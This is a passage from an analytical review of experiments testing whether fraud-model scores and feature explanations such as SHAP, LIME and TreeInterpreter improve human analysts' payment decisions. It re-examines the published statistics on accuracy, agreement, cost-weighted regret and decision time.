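Comparing frauds with frauds and legitimate payments with legitimate payments also weakens the statistical evidence. A simple test on the published accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the reported 0.08 probably includes the correction that the XAI Test prescribes for multiple comparisons, since each extra comparison adds another chance of a fluke. The like-with-like comparison gives a p-value of about 0.08 before any correction, and would probably miss the 10% threshold after it. The experiment therefore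 did not establish that the score made these analysts less accurate, though it may have.

Jesus and colleagues suggest that scores in the review band are uncertain because they lie close to the decision threshold. That would explain why the score did not help, but it would not explain a real loss, because the analysts could have ignored an uninformative score and done as well as before. To do harm, the score must have displaced a better basis for their decisions. Perhaps the analysts looked at fewer details once they had a score, which would also fit the shorter decision times. But they were about as quick with SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and did better in both conditions than with the score alone, so less time per payment cannot fully explain the loss.

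The analysts missed most of the fraud in every condition. They caught 33 of the 92 frauds in the data-only stage and declined a quarter of all payments, although nearly half of the payments were fraudulent. They may have been reluctant to decline more because they had spent years in work where fraud was much rarer. The repeat of the experiment was better suited to examining this possibility.

### Did the analysts agree with each other?

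Jesus and colleagues expected both the score and the explanations to bring the analysts' decisions closer together. To test this, they gave about 12.5% of the cases in each condition to all three analysts, or about 25 shared cases in each of the first two stages and 37 for each explanation method.

The simplest measure is the share of pairs of analysts who made the same decision. It was 76.7% with data only and 63.3% with the score. But people who approve most payments will often agree by accident. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, as Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*:

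κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of agreeing pairs, and Pₑ is the share expected if each analyst decided at random, using the group's overall rates of approval and decline. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Jesus and colleagues report that the analysts approved 77% of payments. Two analysts who each approved 77% at random would both approve 0.77² = 59.3% of the time and both decline 0.23² = 5.3% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 64.6%. The three analysts agreed on 63.3% of their decisions, slightly less than chance would predict. Kappa is therefore about −0.04, or the published −0.02 if one allows for rounding in the 77%.

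With explanations, agreement between analysts (kappa) ranged from 0.15 for SHAP to 0.53 for LIME. Only LIME exceeded the 0.41 measured when analysts saw the data alone. Taken at face value, these results mean that showing the score eliminated the analysts' agreement, and adding LIME raised it above its original level.

There are too few shared cases to support that reading. When three people choose between two options, either all three pairs agree or exactly one does. Pairwise agreement of 76.7% therefore means that the analysts were unanimous on 65% of the shared cases, or about 16 of 25, and 63.3% means that they were unanimous on 45%, or about 11 of 25. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the small set and the high approval rate exaggerated the drop.

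The difference between LIME and SHAP is harder to dismiss. The analysts were unanimous on about 28 of some 37 cases with LIME, and on about 17 of some 37 with SHAP. But this is the most extreme of several possible comparisons, and the two sets contained different payments, so one may have had more obvious cases.

Jesus and colleagues did not give confidence intervals for kappa, which would have shown how uncertain the figures were. Even those intervals would have needed careful interpretation with so little data. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) tested such intervals on simulated ratings in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* and found that they contained the true value less often with three raters than with five or ten. Their smallest samples had 50 cases, about twice as many as the retailer's analysts shared in each of the first two stages. They also warn that kappa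 depends strongly on how common each category is, so values from different studies may not be comparable.

Higher agreement does not necessarily mean better decisions, since three analysts can all approve the same fraud. Analysts shown LIME explanations agreed the most and had the lowest false positive rate, but their recall was only 27%.

### Three methods, three different lists

Jesus and colleagues also ran all three explanation methods on every payment in the experiment and compared the resulting lists of six features. This comparison did not depend on the analysts, so it uses far more data than the agreement figures do.

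| Method | Features used at least once, out of 111 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 34 | 30.6% |
| SHAP | 89 | 80.2% |
| TreeInterpreter | 107 | 96.4% |

LIME's lists were repetitive. Its most common feature appeared in 89.7% of its lists, whereas TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45.3%. An analyst who reads nearly the same list for every payment learns little about the payment under review. Jesus and colleagues think this may be why the analysts liked LIME least.

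For a given payment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their listed features, LIME and SHAP 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%. Two lists of six features drawn at random from 111 would share only about 5%, so the methods agreed more than chance would explain. Still, an analyst who switched from TreeInterpreter to LIME would typically see four or five of the six reasons replaced for the same payment and score.

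Newer work has found similar disagreement elsewhere. In a system for judging credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have every desirable property, and concludes that some disagreement is unavoidable.

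Accuracy, recall and the false positive rate did not differ significantly between the three methods, even though the methods produced very different lists. Perhaps the analysts relied mainly on the payment details and gave the lists little weight, or perhaps the lists influenced them by less than an experiment of this size could detect. A condition with meaningless lists would have helped to tell these possibilities apart, and Amarasinghe and colleagues later added one.

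### Practice, three people and no way to escalate

The analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, with data first, then the score, then explanations. Jesus and colleagues chose this order so that the analysts could get used to each new piece of information before seeing the next. However, it mixes the effect of each screen with the effect of practice or fatigue. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, give the example of people who solve problems first in silence and then with music. If they do better the second time, the music may have helped, or they may have become familiar with the problems.

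The same problem affects the 15-second drop in decision time in the score stage. The analysts already knew the review system, but perhaps not the experiment's version of the task, so they may have sped up with repetition. Practice alone cannot easily explain all the timing results, because decisions with LIME came later but took almost 6 seconds longer than those with the score alone. Still, the experiment does not show how much of the 15 seconds was due to the score.

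Practice affects the accuracy results differently. If it made the analysts better, the score did more harm than the figures show, because accuracy fell despite the extra experience, but the score did less harm if the analysts were getting tired. The partial recovery in the third stage may have come from the explanations, or from the analysts having had 200 cases to learn what a score of 560 meant. An experiment that returned to the score alone at the end could have separated these two effects.

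The usual remedy is to vary the order. Each of the three analysts could have seen the three kinds of screen in a different order, so that every screen came first once, second once and third once. This would have balanced out the effect of practice, but what people learn from one screen might still carry over to the next. An analyst who has seen hundreds of explanations may keep checking the features they listed after the explanations disappear, while an analyst who starts with plain data forms no such habit. Ho and Min show that varying the order gives the right answer only if carry-over effects are equal in both directions, which researchers usually cannot verify in advance.

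The small number of analysts also limits the results because the statistical tests treat every decision as a separate observation, even though the three analysts each made about a third of the decisions in each condition. The p-values therefore indicate whether these three people would probably show the same differences on other payments from the band, but not whether a fourth analyst would. If one of the three distrusted the score and another followed it closely, the averages would describe neither, and Jesus and colleagues did not publish results for each analyst.

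Finally, the analysts had to approve or decline payments that they might have escalated in their normal work. This probably lowered accuracy and agreement on all screens, because they had to guess in the most doubtful cases. A score or an explanation might help an analyst see which payments need a closer look, even if it doesn't help them tell whether a payment is fraudulent, but the experiment could not record this benefit. The decision times also leave out the time a second review would take. At about ten minutes per escalated case, one extra escalation in every 40 payments would cancel out the 15 seconds saved on each.

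## The repeat under working conditions, and why it disagreed

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment because they thought the first one had simplified the analysts' job too much. Half of its payments were fraudulent, the analysts could not escalate, and the accuracy measure gave a $20 payment the same weight as a $2,000 one. They changed all three conditions but kept the same retailer and three analysts. This time the analysts were more accurate with the score than without it, whereas Jesus and colleagues had found the opposite. Explanations slowed the analysts down and had no detectable benefit.

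### Seven versions of the screen

About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and the analysts could approve, decline or escalate each one. They reviewed about 500 payments with each of seven versions of the screen. Five of these were the same as in the first experiment: data only, data with the score, and the score with one of the three kinds of explanation.

The other two versions were placebos, which looked like explanations but had no useful content. "Random" explanations listed features picked by chance. "Irrelevant" ones listed details that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. If analysts did as well with these as with SHAP, any effect of SHAP would probably come from having an explanation on the screen rather than from its content.

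Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they could not give different screens to different groups. Instead, they assigned the payments to the screens at random, and every analyst worked through the screens in the same order: data, then the score, then the explanations. The explanations began with SHAP and ended with the placebos. No analyst saw the same payment twice.

| What the analyst saw | PDR | Mean time | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall | Precision | Approved | Declined | Escalated |
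|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 18.7% | 48.6% | 30.7% | 71.7% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 12.0% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 80.8% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 83.1% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 12.1% | 40.5% | 37.0% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
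| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 8.0% | 38.7% | 43.3% | 85.2% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| Score and random list | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 10.0% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant list | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 9.5% | 29.9% | 36.5% | 85.8% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

(PDR is Percent Dollar Regret, the share of attainable revenue lost through wrong decisions. The analysts also saw the payment data on every screen. LIME's false positive rate is probably a slip, since its accuracy and precision both imply about 8.9%.)

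Accuracy rose by 5.6 points when the analysts saw the score (p = 0.03). Out of 100 payments, 85 of them legitimate, they would have rejected about 16 legitimate payments with data only and 10 with the score, while catching about 7 of the 15 frauds either way. This is a real improvement, because analysts who had simply become more lenient would also have let more fraud through.

Even so, all seven accuracy figures are below 85%, the accuracy an analyst would get by approving everything. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore based their main conclusions on money and time.

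### What a wrong decision costs

Percent Dollar Regret starts from the revenue that the retailer can expect from each payment. If the payment's value is *v*, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Revenue | With the values used |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate payment approved | (1 + λ)*v* | 4*v* |
| Legitimate payment declined | ((1 − β) + (1 − δ)λ)*v* | 3.2*v* |
| Fraud declined | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud approved | α*v* | −3*v* |

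The four parameters came from data analysis and from talking to the analysts after the experiment:

- λ = 3 is the customer's expected future spending, as a multiple of this payment.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a wrongly declined customer abandons the purchase.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that the customer never comes back.
- α = −3 covers the immediate and longer-term costs of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the payment.

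For headphones costing $200, a correct approval is worth $800, of which $600 is future business. Wrongly declining the order reduces the $800 to $640, a loss of $160. Approving a fraudulent order loses $600. A missed fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as a wrong decline of the same value, and declining a payment makes sense if the chance of fraud is above 21%.

Perfect decisions would earn 4*v* on every legitimate payment and nothing on the frauds. PDR is the share of that total which the analysts' mistakes lose:

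PDR = ((β + δλ) × D + |α| × F) / ((1 + λ) × L)

D is the total value of the legitimate payments the analysts declined, F is the total value of the frauds they approved, and L is the total value of all legitimate payments. The vertical bars, which mark an absolute value, are missing from the published formula. Without them, every missed fraud would reduce the regret, and data only would have a PDR of about −3% instead of the published 9.5%, so missed frauds must have been counted as losses in the published results.

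Suppose that 100 payments all have the same value. At the rates in the results table, an analyst with data only would wrongly decline 15.9 of the 85 legitimate ones and miss 7.7 of the 15 frauds. The PDR is then

(0.8 × 15.9 + 3 × 7.7) / (4 × 85) = 35.8 / 340 = 10.5%

The same calculation gives 9.1% with the score. Approving everything would give 13.2% and declining everything 20%, so the analysts did better than either policy, whichever screen they used.

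The published PDR, which uses the real payment values, fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, and the difference was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues explain that the measure responds mainly to missed frauds, which the score did not reduce. In the example, too, missed frauds account for 23.1 of the 35.8 units lost, and turning away six fewer genuine customers saves less than catching two more frauds would. The researchers take the mismatch as a lesson in choosing measures that reflect what the business wants.

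But PDR has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on a few large payments. Each version of the screen had only about 75 frauds, and missing one of $2,000 counts as much as missing a hundred of $20. LIME had the worst published PDR, 11.6%, but would have scored just under 10% if all payments had been the same size. The irrelevant lists, which had the lowest recall by far, would then have scored 11.2% instead of the published 9.7%. Analysts using LIME probably missed larger frauds, which may have been bad luck.

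The small change in PDR is therefore weak evidence that the score made no financial difference. If all payments had the same value, showing the score would beat showing only the data, whatever the two errors cost, because analysts with the score wrongly declined fewer payments and missed no more frauds. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that their conclusions held under other parameter values. That checks whether the conclusions depend on the assumed costs, but not whether they depend on which payments happened to go to which screen.

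### Where the 28 seconds went

Mean decision time fell from 79.2 seconds with data only to 51.3 with the score (p = 0.0001). These means include 600 seconds added for each escalated payment. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that fewer escalations contributed significantly to the saving but do not say how much. Readers can work this out by multiplying each condition's escalation rate by 600 seconds and subtracting the result from its mean time.

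| What the analyst saw | Published mean time | Part due to escalation | Analyst's own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 s | 35.4 s | 43.8 s |
| Data and score | 51.3 s | 13.2 s | 38.1 s |
| Score and SHAP | 67.3 s | 19.2 s | 48.1 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 16.8 s | 48.8 s |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 s | 15.6 s | 42.1 s |
| Score and random list | 56.3 s | 7.2 s | 49.1 s |
| Score and irrelevant list | 62.2 s | 9.6 s | 52.6 s |

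About 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment came from fewer escalations. The analysts themselves saved only about 6 seconds (13%), compared with 15 seconds in the first experiment. Most of the benefit would go to the senior analysts.

The 22 seconds depend on a small number of cases, because the analysts escalated about 29 payments with data only and 11 with the score. They also depend on the assumption that a senior analyst needs ten minutes per case. If the senior analyst needed five minutes, the total saving would be about 17 seconds, and if twenty, about 50 seconds. A retailer or bank using this result would have to substitute its own figure for the time per case.

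The results give no sign that analysts escalated less by guessing at payments they should have escalated. The published accuracy figures count every escalated payment as correct, which most favours the data-only condition because it had the most escalations. Among the payments that analysts decided themselves, accuracy was about 75% with data only and 82% with the score, a slightly larger gap than the published one. The published rates also imply that only about 3 of the 29 payments escalated with data only were fraudulent.

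### Real explanations against placebos

Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly change PDR, accuracy, recall, the false positive rate or the number of escalations, whichever method produced the explanation. Decisions took 16 seconds longer with SHAP than with the score alone (p = 0.01), and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). The 6 extra seconds with LIME were not significant. The analysts still felt more confident in their decisions with the real explanations.

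The placebos gave much the same results as the real explanations. Irrelevant lists also slowed the analysts down, by 11 seconds compared with the score alone (p = 0.08). The one notable difference was that analysts took longer with SHAP than with random lists (p = 0.08) and escalated more often (p = 0.03). SHAP came first and the placebos last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the placebos.

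The time breakdown does not fit that suggestion well. The analysts' own time was almost the same with SHAP (48 seconds) as with random lists (49 seconds), and the whole difference in mean time came from escalations. If the analysts had ignored the random lists, their own time should have fallen back towards the 38 seconds they needed with the score alone. They may have kept reading the lists, or something else, such as tiredness, may have slowed them down.

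Results with a p-value of 0.08 should carry little weight. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a 10% threshold, as in the first experiment, but several of their p-values match those from simple tests with no correction for multiple comparisons. With seven screens and many measures, some differences will look significant by chance. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* warns that omitting this correction can increase false positives, and advises researchers to state how many tests the correction covers.

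Placebo explanations do not always work as well as real ones. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people recruited online to choose the best ages for claiming American Social Security pensions. During ten practice cases, one group received informative explanations of the right answers, another received placebos that told them nothing new, and a third received none. All three groups then worked on ten test cases without help. The group with informative explanations made smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), although the two groups rated their explanations equally satisfying. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found the same pattern with chess puzzles.

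Explanations can therefore improve decisions enough for an experiment to detect it. But the pension explanations taught beginners a rule that a calculator had applied correctly, whereas the fraud analysts were experienced and their lists described a model that is often wrong inside the review band. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to predict whether an explanation will help, by estimating how much information it adds to what people already use. In data from earlier experiments on judging the sentiment of texts, the explanations added little, and people barely improved. In data on detecting deception, people were poor judges without help, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions.

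By that reasoning, the score gave the fraud analysts information they didn't already have, since they turned away fewer genuine customers with it. The lists of features apparently added little more, or nothing the analysts could use.

A placebo test of written explanations supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) turned SHAP values for forecasts of household energy use into fluent prose. The text did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and placebo text raised confidence as well as real text did. However, the readers were language models standing in for people, and a fraud analyst may react differently.

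### Did the analysts miss more fraud with explanations?

The most worrying results are for recall. The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone, but only 38% to 41% with each of the three real explanations. The difference was not significant, and Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that explanations slowed the analysts without changing how well they decided. Their experiment was too small to rule out an effect on decision quality.

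The published rates correspond to analysts catching 37 of 75 frauds with the score, and 87 of 222 with the three explanation methods combined. Recall was 10 points lower with explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 23 points lower to 3 points higher. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The data are therefore compatible with explanations having no effect, but also with explanations causing analysts to miss nearly half of the fraud they would otherwise have caught.

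*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) warns against reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers can choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter and check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Here the interval excludes very little. A true fall of 10 points would mean 1.5 more missed frauds per 100 payments. If all payments had the same value, that would raise PDR by about 1.3 points, roughly cancelling the benefit of the score. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take around 380 frauds per screen, five times as many as the experiment had.

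Recall was also low with the placebos, at 39% for random lists and 30% for irrelevant ones. Across all five screens with a list of features, the analysts caught 37% of the frauds, against 49% on the two screens without a list. A simple test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is stronger evidence of a decline. However, the groups were chosen after the results were known, so this comparison should count for less than one planned in advance.

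If the decline is real, it has at least two possible causes. The six extra lines might have distracted analysts from the details that reveal fraud, whatever the lines contained. Or the analysts might have become tired, or more inclined to approve payments, as the experiment went on. They approved 72% of payments on the first screen, 81% on the second, and about 86% with both placebos at the end. The experiment cannot separate these causes because every screen with a list came after every screen without one.

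### Explaining the disagreement

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the changes they made. In their view, the first experiment was misleading because its artificial base rate did not match what the analysts expected from their daily work, and its measures ignored the costs of errors. The published rates allow a partial check of this explanation.

If the analysts had behaved the same way with 15% fraud, their accuracy would follow from their recall and false positive rate in the first experiment. With data only, it would have been 0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × (100% − 15.7%) = 77.0%.

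| What the analyst saw | First experiment, as published | First experiment, at 15% fraud | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

In the first experiment, Jesus and colleagues reported that analysts were most accurate with data only, but at the real base rate they would have been more accurate with any of the three explanation methods. Analysts wrongly declined fewer payments when they had explanations, and this matters more when 85% of payments are legitimate. Amarasinghe and colleagues are therefore right that an unrealistic mix of payments can produce a misleading result.

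After the adjustment, the score still comes last in the first experiment and clearly beats data alone in the second. The mix of payments cannot explain this disagreement. In the first experiment, analysts with the score caught less fraud and turned away more genuine customers. In the second, they caught about the same amount of fraud and turned away fewer genuine customers, so no choice of base rate or error costs could reverse the score's advantage there. The costs in PDR cannot explain the disagreement either, since accuracy itself moved in opposite directions in the two experiments.

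Perhaps the artificial base rate changed how the analysts behaved. There is good evidence that people respond to how common a target is. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, although they were no worse at telling targets from other objects. The effect was stronger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right.

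Professional experience does not seem to prevent people from missing more fakes when fakes are rare. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked people to decide whether a photograph and an identity card showed the same person. Their first experiment included 24 people with at least a year's experience of checking identity cards and 54 without. Both groups missed a larger share of the fakes when 10% of the cards were fake than when half were.

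The fraud analysts had worked for years with a fraud rate of about 15%, and they got no feedback in either experiment on whether their decisions were right. So they had little chance to notice that half the payments in the first experiment were fraudulent. When they had only the data, they declined 25% of payments in the first experiment and 22% in the second, although fraud was more than three times as common in the first. This supports the idea that they still expected the usual rate of fraud, and it helps to explain why they missed so much of it in the first experiment.

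But those expectations applied to the data-only condition as much as to the score condition, so they do not explain why the score appeared harmful in one experiment and helpful in the other. Analysts who saw the score declined more of the legitimate payments, so it does not seem to have wrongly reassured them. If they had known from experience that a score of 560 usually belongs to a legitimate payment, and had been reassured by it even though half the payments were fraudulent, they should have declined fewer payments of both kinds.

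The option to escalate does not directly explain the reversal either. It raised published accuracy more with data only than with the score, which made the score's benefit look smaller. It may still have changed how analysts approached difficult payments, but neither experiment can show whether it did.

Chance is a serious possible explanation for the disagreement. At 15% fraud, the score lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in the first experiment and raised it by 5.6 points in the second, a difference of 10.5 points. If the true effect were the same both times, sampling error would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 20. The first experiment also provided only weak evidence that the score was harmful.

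The second experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and closer to the analysts' real work. Averaging the two effects, weighted by their precision, gives a gain of about 3 points from the score, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 8. This average assumes that both experiments measured the same effect, which is debatable because the set-up changed so much. Still, it suggests that the second result alone may overstate the benefit of the score.

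The two experiments disagree about explanations less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Neither found that explanations significantly improved analysts' decisions compared with the score alone. The main difference is that analysts took significantly longer with SHAP and TreeInterpreter in the second experiment but not in the first. Part of that extra time came from escalations, which the first experiment did not allow.

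### Three people, one order, no feedback

Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal experiment would have randomly assigned many analysts to different screens. To check whether one unusual analyst had caused the results, they used a regression that adjusted for each analyst's typical speed and the payment's value. The estimates hardly changed. Decisions were 27.9 seconds faster with the score than with data only (p = 0.001), and 15.9 seconds slower with SHAP than with the score alone (p = 0.02).

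The regression accounts for differences in speed among the three analysts but cannot predict how a fourth would respond. This matters less for the retailer, because the experiment included every analyst available for this work. A bank that applied these results to two hundred analysts, some new to the job and many dealing with scams, would be relying on the habits of three people in another industry.

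The fixed order remains the most serious flaw in the comparison between the data-only and score conditions. As in the first experiment, practice may account for part of the difference. According to AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), a summary by members of the research team, the analysts took part periodically, taking time out of their regular work. Their workload and tiredness could therefore have differed from one screen to the next. Assigning payments to screens at random balances the payments but not the analysts' workload or tiredness.

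The analysts pointed out that they received no feedback, which they learn from in their normal work. This especially limits what the experiment shows about explanations. An analyst who learned the outcomes of several hundred payments might discover that one feature in red usually means fraud and another rarely does, and could then use the lists selectively. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose a future experiment in which analysts practise with each screen and receive a performance review before measurements begin.

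## Experiments with students and mixed groups

Two other projects recruited 159 and 37 participants, many more than the retailer's three analysts, but very few of them were fraud analysts. The larger groups make it easier to tell a small effect from no effect, but the results are less certain to apply to professional fraud analysts.

### Students judging a model's alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people tell true alerts from false ones. The participants were mostly students with a basic knowledge of explainable machine learning, and the alerts did not involve payments, although van Ipenburg worked at Rabobank, a Dutch bank.

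In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest had correctly flagged people as earning more than $50,000 a year. For each person, the students saw five facts, the model's score and the model's average score. After answering, they saw the same person again with a SHAP explanation and could change their answer.

Participants in the study by Weerts and colleagues were right 59% of the time before seeing the explanation and 61% afterwards (p = 0.35). An equivalence test ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more in either direction. The published test statistics imply a gain of about 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1 point worse to 3.6 points better, so the rounded percentages make the gain look bigger than it was.

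The students had not simply ignored the explanations. The experiment used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from wrong to right (*b*) with the number that went from right to wrong (*c*):

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The published value is 0.890, from 978 pairs of answers. That fits *b* = 74 and *c* = 62, since 11² / 136 = 0.890. So the students changed their answers in about one case in seven after seeing SHAP, and they were almost as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as the reverse.

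This is the best evidence so far that explanations have little effect on accuracy, though the students had an easier reading task than fraud analysts do. The screen showed only five facts, so there was little for an explanation to pick out. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save time and effort only when a case had many features. The students had also just committed to an answer, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The test treats all 978 pairs as independent, although they came from 102 people judging the same ten alerts.

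The second experiment at least partly removed the first two of these problems. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate and doctoral students, judged predictions about whether Portuguese pupils would pass mathematics. The task had 13 features, and each participant saw half of the predictions with SHAP from the start and half without it. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. The timing data violated the assumptions of the statistical test, so the experiment does not show whether SHAP affected speed. Self-reported mental effort did not change significantly in either experiment.

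Participants wrote down their reasons after each decision, and these did differ noticeably in five of 14 alerts when SHAP was on the screen. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 with it. For another, 1 of 17 participants without SHAP mentioned the pupil's plans for higher education, compared with 8 of 27 with it. Weerts and colleagues conclude that a large SHAP value can draw attention to a fact people would otherwise overlook.

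The researchers picked out these examples by searching many words for big differences, so some may be flukes. In one of the five, the SHAP value was only −0.01, yet mentions of the fact rose from 1 in 28 to 4 in 16. If that rise was not due to chance, appearing in the list may matter as much as the size of the bar. They found no case in which SHAP led people to stop considering a fact, which is evidence against the idea that explanations save time by letting readers skip things.

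The first group of students also discussed their decisions afterwards and wrote 22 reports. They cited the facts of the case most often, followed by the model's score. They used SHAP mostly to check the score, taking an explanation that made sense as support for it and mentally adjusting the score when the explanation did not make sense. One group argued that a low score deserved less weight because SHAP showed that a capital gain had lowered it, which the group found "quite counter-intuitive". Weerts and colleagues worry about this dependence on the score because such scores often don't match the actual frequency of what they predict. They then turned to explanations based on similar past cases, in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019).

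### Eight ways to fill in a missing feature

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published the more recent experiment in April 2026. It included real card payments, and five of its 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Feedzai employed most of the researchers.

The 37 participants made 3,735 reviews, about 100 each. The cases concerned card fraud (54 features), high-risk pregnancies (6), defaults on German loans (20), low income (10) and home-equity credit (22). Only 10% to 13% of those taking part said they knew the field for four of the five datasets, and 38% did for the fifth. The participants were better prepared to read the explanations, since 25 of them already knew about Shapley values.

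The experiment compared eight versions of SHAP that use the same formula but differ in what they substitute for a feature treated as unknown.

The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a model that scores payments from new accounts at 560 and all others at 160. Half of all accounts are new, and the buyer's account is two hours old. The column also assumes that the model receives account age in days, that the average account is more than a day old and that ages range up to ten years.

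| Formulation | What stands in for an unknown feature | Points for the new account |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | The number zero | 0 |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average value | +400 |
| Uniform | Any value in the feature's range, all equally likely | +400 |
| Marginal | The value in a randomly chosen past case, which supplies all the unknown features together | +200 |
| Joint-marginal | A value from past cases, drawn separately for each unknown feature | +200 |
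| Conditional | The value in past cases that resemble this one in the known features | +140 |
| Counterfactual | The value in an altered version of this case that would change the model's prediction | +400 |
| Filtered conditional | The value in past cases whose scores fall in a chosen range, here the low scores | +400 |

The zero baseline does worst here. An age of zero days describes a brand-new account, so replacing the real age with zero changes nothing, and age gets no points in the explanation even though it is the only feature the model uses. The marginal and joint-marginal versions give the same result because only one feature matters. With more features they can differ, since drawing values separately can produce combinations that never occur, such as a two-hour-old account with twenty past orders.

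Computing all eight formulations exactly would be too slow for live use, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate them. This kept the computation method the same, but some estimates were less accurate than others. The top feature in the estimate matched the one from a slower reference calculation in 80% to 90% of cases for six of the formulations, 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version.

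Each explanation included a bar chart of the four features with the largest contributions, and participants could look up the raw facts of the case. Some cases had no explanation, as a control. Participants decided "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. They couldn't escalate cases. The order of the conditions was random, unlike at the retailer.

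### Confidence rose, but accuracy did not

The results are odds ratios. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. An odds ratio of 1.19 would raise those odds to 4.76, so that person would be right 83% of the time. An odds ratio of 0.76 would lower their accuracy from 80% to 75%, and a ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged.

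| Formulation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57* | × 1.16* |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49* | 1.17 | × 1.03 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79* | × 1.11* |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | × 1.01 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52* | × 1.06 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58* | 1.23 | × 1.05 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55* | 1.25 | × 1.00 |
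| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30* | 0.68* | × 1.04 |

(Accuracy, confidence and time are relative to cases with no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation. An asterisk means p < 0.05 according to the published standard errors.)

No formulation changed accuracy significantly. Assuming the reviews were split equally among the nine conditions, the average odds ratio across the eight explanations was about 0.95, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 1.26. By that interval, a participant who was right 80% of the time without an explanation would be right between 74% and 83% of the time with one. This range is much narrower than the retailer's three analysts could provide, but it still allows for a loss of accuracy that would matter to a bank.

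Confidence rose most with the conditional version, whose odds ratio of 1.58 would raise a 50% share of "strong" ratings to 61%. The paper's abstract calls the increase consistent, which is too strong, because the uniform version had practically no effect and the marginal version's effect was small enough to be chance. Three of the increases are clear, but a fourth, for the filtered conditional version, would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for eight comparisons. Averaged over all eight, the odds ratio was about 1.29, with an interval of roughly 1.07 to 1.56.

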